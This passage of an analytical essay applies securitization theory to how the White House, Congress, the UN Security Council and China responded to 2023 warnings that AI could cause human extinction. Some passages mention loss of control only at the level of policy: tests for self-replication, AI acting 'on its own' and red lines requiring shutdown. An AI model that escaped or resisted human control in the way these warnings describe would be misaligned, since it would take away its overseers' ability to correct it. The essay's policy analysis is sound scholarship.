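The officials who chose these numbers were aiming at the next generation of models, as they had in July. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) also predicted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would report on "future large AI models". Focusing on future models was sensible if the danger lay in systems that did not yet exist, and the government could have learned of a model before it was built because the reporting duty covered planned training. But the first general-purpose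 models thought to have clearly passed 10²⁶ operations came out in early 2025, just after President Trump revoked the order.

### An emergency law for a reporting rule

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The act's best-known power, in Title I, allows a president to make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other orders (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Senator Phil Gramm once called the act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law", according to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*.

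Biden presented his use of the Defense Production Act as exceptional, saying the government turned to it "in the most urgent of moments", such as mobilizing for war or developing vaccines during the pandemic. Some critics agreed that the act was meant for emergencies and objected to its use on AI for that reason. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argues that stretching a law meant for "true crisis" endangers its legitimate use. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, complains that Biden used a Cold War defense law for an order driven by concerns about much broader harms, including discrimination and lost jobs. That is true of the order as a whole, but its reporting duty was mostly about weapons, hacking and human control of AI.

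The legal details make the measure look much more ordinary. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Biden used the act's power to gather information, under Title VII, rather than its power to compel production, under Title I. The Congressional Research Service describes the power to obtain information from private industry as a way to assess the country's industrial base. Biden's stated legal purpose was similar: to verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This wording treats AI as a supply the country needs, like steel, and does not mention anyone's survival.

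In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think the reporting duty fits within normal politics, because drug and aircraft makers routinely report their test results to the government. By contrast, they think a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first.

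The comparison with drugs and aircraft is fair about the burden on companies, but the AI rule came about differently. Congress wrote laws specifically for those industries. For AI, Biden used a general defence law to do what would otherwise have needed a new statute, and lawyers were unsure whether he could. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* predicted a debate over whether a president could compel such disclosures by executive order. If an exceptional measure is one that an appeal to danger makes possible, there is a weak case for calling the reporting duty exceptional.

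On balance, the reporting requirement was ordinary administration by an unusual legal route. Companies had to hand over information, much of which the leading ones had already agreed to share in some form. They could still train and sell whatever they liked. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) counts the act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing advanced models, but concludes that robust oversight "would almost certainly require new legislation".

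One measure in the order did rest on a declared national emergency, which President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity by foreign hackers. Biden cited that emergency when he told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The measure addressed the threat from foreign adversaries, a much more familiar subject for emergency powers than an AI system escaping human control.

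The reporting duty may matter more as a precedent. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in a dispute over safety guardrails. The Institute for Law & AI thinks he was probably threatening to use Title I, which it calls "an enormous escalation", and says that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not apply to AI at all. Lawfare notes that powers designed for "steel mills and tank factories" fit such a dispute awkwardly. In the terms of the looser 1998 test, Biden's order helped build a platform for emergency measures, though Hegseth's aims were unrelated to protecting humanity from AI.

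### Harris rewrites the claim

On 1 November, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley Park, Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She spoke of AI-enabled cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and of "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often called these existential threats because "they could endanger the very existence of humanity". She said the threats were "without question" profound and demanded global action.

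Harris accepted the threat more plainly than Sunak had in his October speech. But she also changed the claim. Both of her examples involve people misusing AI, and she left out the scientists' most distinctive warning, that AI systems might act against everyone's wishes.

Harris then changed the meaning of "existential" by applying it to harms to individuals and to democracy. She asked whether it was not existential for an old man when he lost his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with deepfake photographs, or for a young father's family when he was imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked the same about democracy when people could no longer tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum" of risk.

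Harris named individuals, families, communities and institutions as referent objects alongside humanity. The pause letter had also mixed large dangers with smaller ones, but Harris did so openly, to argue that a future danger to everyone should not draw attention away from harms that some people already suffer.

Harris's argument about the word "existential" is weak. Losing health insurance can destroy a person's life, but the scientists use the word to distinguish dangers humanity could not recover from, and Harris's usage erases that distinction. Her argument about what governments owe people is much stronger, because a vice president is responsible for people whom an algorithm has already harmed and can help them without waiting to learn whether Hinton is right.

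Frank wrote in CSIS's commentary that Harris's speech was arguably "a more diplomatic version" of what the summit's critics were saying. Many civil society groups in London that week had gathered at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley. Harris addressed these groups as well as the governments, and announced that ten philanthropies had committed $200 million for work on rights, workers and transparency.

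Côté's account of the active audience fits her speech well. She accepted the alarm, chose which dangers it referred to, and proposed her own remedies. These were legislation, enforcement of existing law, and a new US AI Safety Institute to write standards for testing models. None of them was exceptional. Widening the range of dangers also made exceptional measures harder to justify, because a government can't give every danger top priority, and nobody would halt an industry over an insurance algorithm that a regulator could order a company to fix.

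### Who named extinction and who named loss of control

Officials took up different parts of the warning depending on whether they were speaking in public or drafting technical rules.

| Speaker or document | Extinction or humanity's survival | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Kirby, 31 May | No, although a reporter asked about it | No |
| Easterly, 31 May | Yes, in reply to the signatories | No |
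| Voluntary commitments, 21 July | No | In part, through tests for self-replication |
| Biden at the signing, 30 October | No | No |
| Executive Order 14110, 30 October | No | Yes, in a definition and in the tests to report |
| Harris in London, 1 November | Yes, as a result of misuse | No |

Biden's speech at the signing dealt with hackers, dangerous weapons, scams, discrimination and children's mental health. He joked about hearing a deepfake of himself and wondering when he had said that. He said that people needed to govern the technology, but he did not suggest that it might one day resist control.

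Raimondo, whose department received the reports and housed the new institute, also spoke mostly about practical work. At Bletchley she presented the institute as a way to evaluate the risks of frontier models and asked companies and universities to help. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had said in April that AI would "drastically alter the threat landscape", a phrase a security official might use for any powerful new weapon.

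Loss of control thus appeared in the documents that specialists had to apply but not in the speeches that voters might hear, probably because it is easy to add to a list of things to test and hard to explain from a podium, as Jean-Pierre found in March. Officials could ask for test results without believing that a model would escape. Including loss of control in the definition was therefore a real but small concession to the scientists, and it did not hurt the administration's standing with people who found the idea absurd.

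### Congress in 2023

Congress was the audience with the most formal power. It could have created a licensing agency or forbidden certain training runs, subject to the president's signature and the courts. It had also, in effect, given formal support to Biden's reporting rule long before the rule existed, by passing the Defense Production Act and repeatedly extending it. Rita Floyd's doubt about whether audiences matter fits this case, since Biden did not have to persuade anyone in Congress before he signed the executive order.

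Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, tried to educate his colleagues before they wrote a law. Between September and December he held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums with three other senators, two of them Republicans. Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates came to the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked everyone whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. Like the extinction statement, the question was easy to agree to because it did not specify what the government should do. Hawley objected to letting the heads of the largest technology companies advise senators in private.

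The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about "guarding against doomsday scenarios". Senate leaders gave the scientists' main concern its own meeting, but other forums in the series covered elections, copyright, privacy and jobs. The following May, Schumer's group published a roadmap whose most prominent request was at least $32 billion a year for research and development.

Members of Congress also proposed bills on particular dangers. In April 2023 a bipartisan group proposed barring federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Other bills would have set up a national commission on AI or had the health department assess whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. In November, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and others proposed transparency and certification rules for high-risk systems. The most demanding plan was the framework that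 Blumenthal and Hawley published in September, an outline without legislative text. Under it, an independent body would license developers of advanced models such as GPT-4. Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk from AI that year.

| Question | White House and agencies | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Does it accept that the threat is existential? | Harris and Easterly said so, Biden did not | A few members, such as Blumenthal |
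| Does it give the threat priority? | It gives AI priority, but mostly for other reasons | One forum out of nine |
| Does it back an exceptional measure? | No, it chose promises and reports | No, the strongest plan was for licences |
| Can it authorize one? | Sometimes, under laws that Congress has passed | Yes |

The lack of a statute is only modest evidence that Congress rejected the warning. The House spent three weeks of October without a speaker, and Congress passed unusually few laws of any kind in 2023. Members who wanted to regulate AI also disagreed about whether to use an agency, lawsuits or existing regulators. Still, Congress had passed the PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, so it can act quickly when most of its members believe waiting is dangerous. Representative Anna Eshoo, co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus and one of the members most interested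 in the subject, welcomed the July commitments and said that AI could "threaten our safety and our rights" (Vote Smart, *Eshoo Applauds Biden Administration and Technology Companies' Commitment to AI Safety*, 2023). This was a case for regulation, but it fell well short of declaring an emergency.

Biden did not ask Congress for emergency powers either. "We need Congress to act," he said at the signing, and thanked Schumer for his work on AI legislation. The laws he then requested would have limited the personal data that technology companies collect and banned advertising targeted at children.

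## The UN Secretary-General and the Security Council

Unlike the White House, which could order American companies to hand over test results, UN Secretary-General António Guterres could not order any company or government to do anything. The UN Charter makes him the organization's chief administrator. Article 99 also lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace, but the Council decides whether to act. Otherwise he can give speeches, commission reports and invite people to meetings. He is about the closest thing humanity has to an official spokesman, but he depends on governments to carry out his proposals.

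### A warning on loan

On 12 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, Guterres opened a press conference about hate and lies online by talking about AI. According to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said the alarm bells over generative AI were "deafening" and that its developers were ringing them loudest. He said these experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity" on a par with nuclear war, and added, "We must take those warnings seriously."

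Guterres passed on the signatories' claim without making it himself, much as Sunak did in October. He also strengthened it, since they had only put AI "alongside" nuclear war. Massoud (2023) then dropped the attribution in the opening line of a news report, writing that Guterres himself had warned that AI threatened humanity as much as nuclear war.

Guterres then immediately said that generative AI must not distract people from the damage digital technology was already doing. He used the word "now" four times while listing that damage, and he used the phrase "clear and present global threat" only for disinformation and hate.

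An Al Jazeera reporter pointed out that Guterres had been quoting other people and asked for his own assessment. He answered that the central problem was "the possible removal of human agency", and that everything possible should be done to avoid creating "a monster that nobody will be able to control". He went further than he had in his prepared remarks, and spoke more plainly about loss of control than Biden or Harris did in public that autumn.

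Guterres was cautious about remedies. A reporter asked him whether the UN should use its convening power on AI when world leaders gathered that September. He replied that a member state had already announced a summit and that the UN would not compete with it. He would appoint an advisory body instead. He favoured an agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an idea that Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had published in May. He liked the IAEA because it rests on expert knowledge and has some regulatory functions, "even if limited". But when the same reporter asked him to expand, he said that "only Member States can create it".

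### The speech of 18 July

Britain, which hosted the summit, also gave Guterres his audience. It held the Council's presidency in July and used it to convene the first formal meeting on AI, so he did not need to invoke Article 99. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by the independent organization Security Council Report, describes the meeting as apparently part of a wider British campaign to draw attention to AI.

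The British ambassador, Woodward (2023), circulated a concept note to guide the speakers in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*. She wrote that "many leading experts" had warned that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity. Her three closing questions for members covered responsible development, the UN's own use of AI and the risk that AI could worsen conflicts, but not the danger to humanity.

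Guterres spoke first. He said that malicious use of AI could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and he called AI's interaction with nuclear weapons and biotechnology deeply alarming. He again attributed the largest claim to others, saying that AI's "creators themselves" had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He added that without action on those risks "we are derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations".

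In those two sentences, Guterres assigned governments a duty without vouching for the danger he gave as the reason for it. That was honest, because he had no way of checking the claim. But it meant his case was only as credible as the people he cited, many of whom were selling the technology.

Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI and named three models for it. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the Security Council. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards that states apply through their own laws. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews research and has no power over anyone. The Council's record joins the three with "and", but *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023) uses "or". The difference matters a little because "or" lets a government support the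 proposal while wanting only a panel of scientists.

Guterres also said AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already public, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could cross the world "leaving very little trace". These are good objections to the IAEA model, since its inspectors rely on measuring uranium. He did not mention the large computing clusters used for training, which are easier to find.

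The Secretary-General's most demanding request was for states to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. This was conventional arms control, since governments have also banned landmines and blinding lasers by treaty. He asked for no exceptional measures against the existential risk itself, so his speech falls short of a full securitizing move.

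### Clark's briefing

Security Council Report had expected Demis Hassabis and the investor Kai-Fu Lee to brief the Council. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences did so instead.

Clark argued that governments could not leave the development of AI solely to companies. He saw two sources of danger, misuse and unpredictability. A system that helps people understand biology might also help them make biological weapons. Developers also did not understand their own systems, "as though we are building engines without understanding the science of combustion", so some faults and uses became apparent only after release. He asked delegates to think of AI as a kind of human labour that companies can sell at the speed of a computer, which would give those companies great political influence.

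He proposed testing as the remedy. He said that nobody had standards for checking frontier systems for misuse, discrimination or safety, so companies knew more than the governments that were supposed to hold them to account. He warned that governments that did not invest in testing risked regulatory capture and "handing over the future to a narrow set of private-sector actors".

Clark, the only company founder in the room, did not mention extinction or existential risk, although Guterres had just attributed warnings of such risks to AI's creators and the head of Clark's company had signed the extinction statement seven weeks earlier. Zeng did say that AI could cause human extinction.

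### What the fifteen members said

The UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) is the verbatim record of the session, at which all fifteen members spoke. It is useful evidence of acceptance because it contains the audience's own words. But diplomats generally read out statements that their governments have approved beforehand, so the record shows what governments were willing to say but is poor evidence of whether Guterres or Clark persuaded anybody. The concept note also included no question about extinction, which makes a delegate's silence on it weaker evidence of disbelief.

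A Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The last column of the table shows what each member could contribute to authorizing an exceptional measure.

| Member | Accepts that the threat is existential? | Gives it priority? | Backs an exceptional measure? | Can authorize one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | No, it leaves that to "some, more alarmist" | No | No | One vote |
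| Brazil | No, but AI could "break our societies" | No | No | One vote |
| China | No, but it speaks of risks beyond human control | In part, it calls safety "the bottom line" | No | One vote and a veto |
| Ecuador | In part, mainly about robots in war | In words | No, it wants binding rules and a weapons ban | One vote |
| France | No | No | No | One vote and a veto |
| Gabon | No, it sees a threat to peace | No | No | One vote |
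| Ghana | No, but it recalls technologies that could cause global disaster | No | No | One vote |
| Japan | No | No | No | One vote |
| Malta | No | No | No, it wants a weapons ban | One vote |
| Mozambique | Not without credible evidence | Only if evidence emerges | No, it offers a treaty if evidence emerges | One vote |
| Russia | No, it doubts any link to peace and security | No | No, it opposes supranational oversight | One vote and a veto |
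| Switzerland | No | No | No | One vote |
| United Arab Emirates | No | It wants rules "before it is too late", for AI in general | No, it warns against overregulation | One vote |
| United Kingdom | No, but it mentions "risks to humanity" | In part, with this meeting and a summit | No | One vote and a veto |
| United States | No | No | No | One vote and a veto |

No Council member used the word "extinction", and only Ecuador and Mozambique used "existential". Thirteen of the fifteen mentioned false or misleading information, a problem governments already knew from social media.

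Ecuador came closest to accepting the scientists' warning. Its delegate said that the "robotization of conflicts" posed "an existential challenge that the Council cannot neglect". He was talking about weapons, although the remark could pass for agreement with the extinction statement if read alone. He then raised the alignment problem, describing it as the question of how to ensure that AI's discoveries "serve us rather than destroy us", and compared it to questions that Einstein and Oppenheimer had asked. This was much nearer to Hinton's concern, but he wanted a legally binding framework and a ban on autonomous weapons that people could not sufficiently control.

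Mozambique had not accepted that AI posed an existential risk, but its delegate said it would be crucial to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI's use if "credible evidence" of such a risk emerged. He had already called it reasonable to worry that AI might become impossible to control safely, and mentioned possible "catastrophic outcomes". No other member said what would change its position. The delegate did not explain who would judge the evidence or what would count as credible. Supporters of the warning would object that conclusive evidence might arrive too late, and negotiating a treaty takes years.

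Albania's delegate attributed the fear for civilization to people "more alarmist" than himself, but he agreed that the speed of AI's development raised serious questions, partly because engineers often could not explain their models' outputs. Ghana's delegate, drawing a lesson from the atomic bomb, said that if one country builds autonomous weapons to gain an advantage, others will try to cancel out that advantage. He called the lack of human control over such weapons a risk "the world cannot afford or ignore", and he proposed that states voluntarily tell one another about their AI-enabled systems.

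Gabon and Malta treated AI as a threat to peace that regulation could contain. Gabon's delegate was worried about terrorists, hackers and the theft of sensitive data, and wanted the UN to build a regulatory framework with control mechanisms. Malta's delegate said the Council had an "anticipatory role" and should watch developments closely, but most of her proposals were about ethics, human rights and common standards.

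The American delegate listed misinformation, bias and inequality, malicious cyber operations and human rights abuses as risks of AI. He said no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". The measures he described were voluntary guidelines and a proposed declaration on military AI. Six weeks earlier, the White House had said it was taking the extinction warning "extremely seriously", but the delegate did not pass it on to the Council.

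France and Russia continued an existing quarrel in their remarks on AI. The French delegate thought that "above all" generative AI could intensify information warfare, and pointed to the campaigns accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia's delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the main threat came from AI's "unscrupulous champions" in the West and accused American intelligence services of manipulating what people see online. Each delegate identified an enemy and a referent object smaller than humanity, which fits Buzan and Wæver's point that states easily see each other as threats.

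### Brazil's objection to the room

Brazil's delegate began with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, then questioned whether the Council should be holding the discussion. He said that companies had developed AI mostly for civilian use, so it was "premature" to treat it mainly as a matter of peace and security. He urged the Council to be careful "not to overly securitize the topic" by concentrating the discussion there. He preferred the General Assembly, where every state has a seat.

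Securitization theorists would recognize the Brazilian delegate's point, because putting a subject before the Security Council already treats it as a security matter, whatever anyone then says about it. Brazil also had an interest in whether the Council took up AI, since it has no veto there and would lose its seat when its two-year term ended. Yet its delegate did not reject security language altogether, and wanted a "very stern warning" about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction.

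Ghana agreed that the wider membership should shape any rules. Russia objected to the venue on different grounds. Polyanskiy said that Britain's concept note gave no concrete argument linking AI to peace and security, and that experts would probably need years to establish what the risks were. He said he had asked an AI system whether AI was a threat and that its answer supported his view, but the answer he read out began with the statement that AI "can pose certain threats to international peace and security" and went on to mention cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation.

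Polyanskiy also opposed supranational oversight bodies for AI, an objection that applied to the strongest version of Guterres's proposal. Russia's veto would not necessarily block such a body, since states can set one up by treaty or through the General Assembly. A bigger difficulty was that no member endorsed the proposed body by name, although several praised the Secretary-General's wider efforts.

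### Whether the Council decided anything

The meeting ended at 12:15 p.m., after a little over two hours. Members did not vote on a resolution or adopt a statement, but nobody had asked them to, so this is poor evidence that they rejected the warning. Security Council Report had written on 2 July that "no outcome is anticipated".

Later meetings produced little more. In October 2024 the Council adopted a Swiss-drafted statement on science and technology in general. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), members committed to considering scientific advances more systematically. The United States convened another meeting on AI that December. South Korea's president chaired a debate in September 2025, with Yoshua Bengio among the expected speakers. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members differed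 over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national rules.

In March 2026, Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) called the Council's work on technology "limited, fragmented, and politically contested", and blamed divisions among the permanent members in particular. It recommended an informal group of experts, similar to the working group Zeng had suggested in 2023. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) notes that such a group first met on 18 November 2026. This was more than three years after the Council's first debate on AI.

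### From an advisory body to a scientific panel

Guterres had more success outside the Council. In October 2023 he appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It published an interim report that December and a final one, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members' recommendations included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. They did not recommend an agency with inspection powers, but thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. Mozambique had taken a similar position on a treaty.

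That same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which Guterres described in UNDG's *Great Power, Greater Responsibility* as "the first universal agreement on the governance of AI". The General Assembly set up the scientific panel in 2025, and UN India reports that it has 40 members. Governments chose something close to the climate panel, the weakest of the three models Guterres had offered the Council.

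The panel's findings still carry some weight because governments created the panel. In June 2026 it warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether the technology acted "on its own" or malicious people misused it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Clark and most of the Council had left out the possibility of AI acting on its own in 2023. The warning might partly provide the credible evidence that Mozambique wanted, though "catastrophic" is a smaller claim than "existential".

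Governments held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the following month. GDN Online reports that they did not intend it to produce a treaty. According to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres told them that an experiment was under way on their societies "without a plan and without consent". He was now criticizing the developers himself rather than repeating their warnings.

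### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. Clark had asked the Council for much of this in 2023. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

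Guterres repeated the call to the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account". Governments regulate these industries closely but allow them to operate, so the comparison supports strict rules rather than emergency powers. However, he set a deadline, which made this request more urgent than his 2023 proposal.

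In 2023 the Secretary-General wanted states to finish a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In the week before he addressed the Council, about 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to open negotiations on a binding agreement, and he again asked for the talks to begin. The new deadline is in November 2027, almost eleven months after he leaves office.

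## China as an audience for the warnings

Any worldwide limit on training large AI models would have needed China's agreement in 2023, because China was the main competitor of the United States in advanced AI. Yet hardly anyone addressed a warning to the Chinese government. Most of the people who issued warnings that year were American, Canadian or British, and they addressed their own governments and companies.

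When a rival country warns of a danger, a government has to judge the rival's motives as well as the danger itself. American officials who wanted China to develop AI more slowly would have had a reason to warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous. A government that agrees a danger is existential also finds it harder to refuse the proposed remedy, which its rival may have written. The government may publicly dismiss a danger that it takes seriously in private. It may also repeat the warning without believing it, to gain a place in negotiations.

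Tsinghua CISS, a security think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has voiced this suspicion, arguing that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes its companies "both sources of danger and essential partners in control". A Chinese official who accepted the warning on those terms would also accept that the Americans were indispensable.

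The Chinese government, Chinese scientists and Chinese companies were separate audiences. The government could order a company to stop training a model without facing an independent legislature or a competitive election, so a speaker needed to persuade very few people. But outsiders cannot observe those people's debates, so they have to rely on what officials publish and weigh each document by its authority.

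### The pause button and the exclusive clubs

Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, gave one of the fullest official responses of the year in the Security Council debate of 18 July. According to the UN Security Council record, he said that AI's effects might exceed the limits of human understanding, and that ethical principles should stop the technology from running away "like a wild horse". He asked countries to prevent risks beyond human control and to ensure that humankind could "press the pause button at critical moments".

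Zhang's call for the ability to pause demanded much less than the pause letter, which asked laboratories to stop immediately above a stated level of capability. He did not say which systems he had in mind, what would count as a critical moment or who would press the pause button. He also wanted each country to govern AI according to its own conditions, so he probably meant that each government should have its own button. That would not protect a country from a dangerous model trained in another.

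Later in the speech, Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony, building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development. The two demands both fit what Beijing wanted, which was control over AI without foreign control over China. But they conflict if the pause is to be international. Governments would have to check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model, and the most practical way to do this is to track and restrict advanced chips. Zhang condemned technological barriers and made no exception for those that might protect everybody.

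The pause letter would have suited Chinese companies. None of them was known to have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4, so a six-month halt above that level would have barely restricted them and would have given them time to catch up. Some Americans opposed the letter for this reason. Yet Zhang did not endorse it, perhaps because he feared that a temporary ceiling would become permanent. He told the Council that China would "continue to prioritize development". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

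### Chips, the Initiative and Bletchley

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. The new rule scored each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it could perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scored 4,800 or more generally needed an export licence. Nvidia's A800 scored 4,992 (312 × 16). The original controls, from October 2022, applied only to chips that also had very fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia had slowed the A800's connections in order to sell it in China. The new rule removed the condition on connection speed.

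The next day, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, President Xi Jinping announced principles for governing AI. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called for testing based on levels of risk and for ensuring "that AI always remains under human control". It opposed "exclusive groups" and said that "unilateral coercive measures" were disrupting the AI supply chain. Officials must have drafted this before they saw the new American rule, so they were presumably complaining about the 2022 controls.

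The Initiative is not a securitizing move. It says that governing AI "bears on the future of humanity", but the dangers it names are mostly terrorism, disinformation, interference in other states' affairs and the loss of personal data. It does not mention extinction. It also calls for developers to share AI under open-source terms, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang's pause button, because no government can switch off every copy of a model that people have downloaded and can run on their own machines.

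China then attended the Bletchley summit, after a dispute in Britain over whether it should be there. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, urged him to withdraw the invitation because she thought Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Relations were already tense, since newspapers had reported in September that police had arrested a researcher in Parliament on suspicion of spying for China. Sunak answered in his October speech that no serious strategy for AI could leave out a leading AI power. He and Truss disagreed about who belonged in the audience for the warnings. Sunak was right if the danger was the one described in the extinction statement, because a careless laboratory in China would threaten Britain as much as a careless one in California. Truss's objection had more force for the summit's other subjects, such as cyberattacks, where the Chinese state was a suspect.

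Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, represented China. He told the summit that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI, a principle taken from the Initiative. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but this is weak evidence that it accepted the warning. As Sheehan notes, the Declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would make the rules without them. The smaller group that discussed testing on the second day did meet without China, and to Beijing it must have looked like one of the exclusive clubs.

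The chip controls made American appeals for restraint less credible. Biden signed his executive order thirteen days after tightening them, and it only required American developers to report on their most powerful models. Washington had thus restricted computing power for Chinese companies but not for its own. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said in 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans wanted China to slow down for reasons unrelated to human extinction.

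This is not evidence that the danger was invented. The controls began before ChatGPT existed, and American officials justified them mainly on military grounds. Someone who sincerely feared a race to build dangerous AI might also want fewer countries in it.

Chip controls hindered an appeal more directly in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also asked Washington in his essay not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. The state-backed *Global Times* described the proposal as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes Foreign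 Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calling the American discussion "fear-mongering".

Amodei may have thought that the chip controls would make a slowdown safer, because American companies could pause without losing their lead. For a Chinese listener, this was the main reason to refuse. But the official reaction was harsher than opinion among Chinese technologists and policy specialists. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) describes them as sceptical of a slowdown without rejecting it. Even the *Global Times* carried a milder view on the day Guo spoke. Its article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), reported Chinese experts' criticism of Washington but also one expert's view that no winner of the race could escape AI's risks.

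### Scientists who gave the warning themselves

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences went much further than Zhang at the July debate, telling the Council that "near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction". His reasoning differed from Hinton's. He said that existing systems had no real understanding, but AI might exploit human weaknesses such as deception and distrust without knowing what death or a human being was. He therefore opposed using AI for diplomatic negotiations or final decisions about nuclear weapons. On the longer-term risk, he said people had not given a superintelligent system any practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades.

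Zeng works for a state academy, but he presented these as his personal views, and Britain held the Council's presidency when he was invited to speak. Zhang thanked him for his insights and did not repeat the word "extinction". The speech is therefore good evidence of one prominent Chinese scientist's beliefs, but very weak evidence of what his government did.

He had already signed the extinction statement in May, as had Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies. The most influential Chinese voice was probably Andrew Yao, also of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award in 2000. In October 2023, Yao joined Hinton and Bengio on a paper warning of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to be ready to halt the development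 of models with worrying capabilities.

Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists also attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety that autumn, at Ditchley Park in England. The participants recommended red lines for AI systems. If a system crossed one, people would have to shut it down immediately, along with all its copies. This recommendation added some of the detail missing from Zhang's proposal for a pause button, and it came closer to an exceptional measure than anything Beijing or Washington proposed that year.

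A Chinese official who distrusted Altman as a rival could hear much the same argument from these scientists, including Yao, who had left a career in the United States to teach in Beijing. Sheehan writes that senior academics often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate. Lan Xue, who also co-wrote the October paper, chaired an expert committee that advised the science ministry on AI. Wen Gao of Peking University, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper on machines that improve themselves. He and his colleagues argued that the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures.

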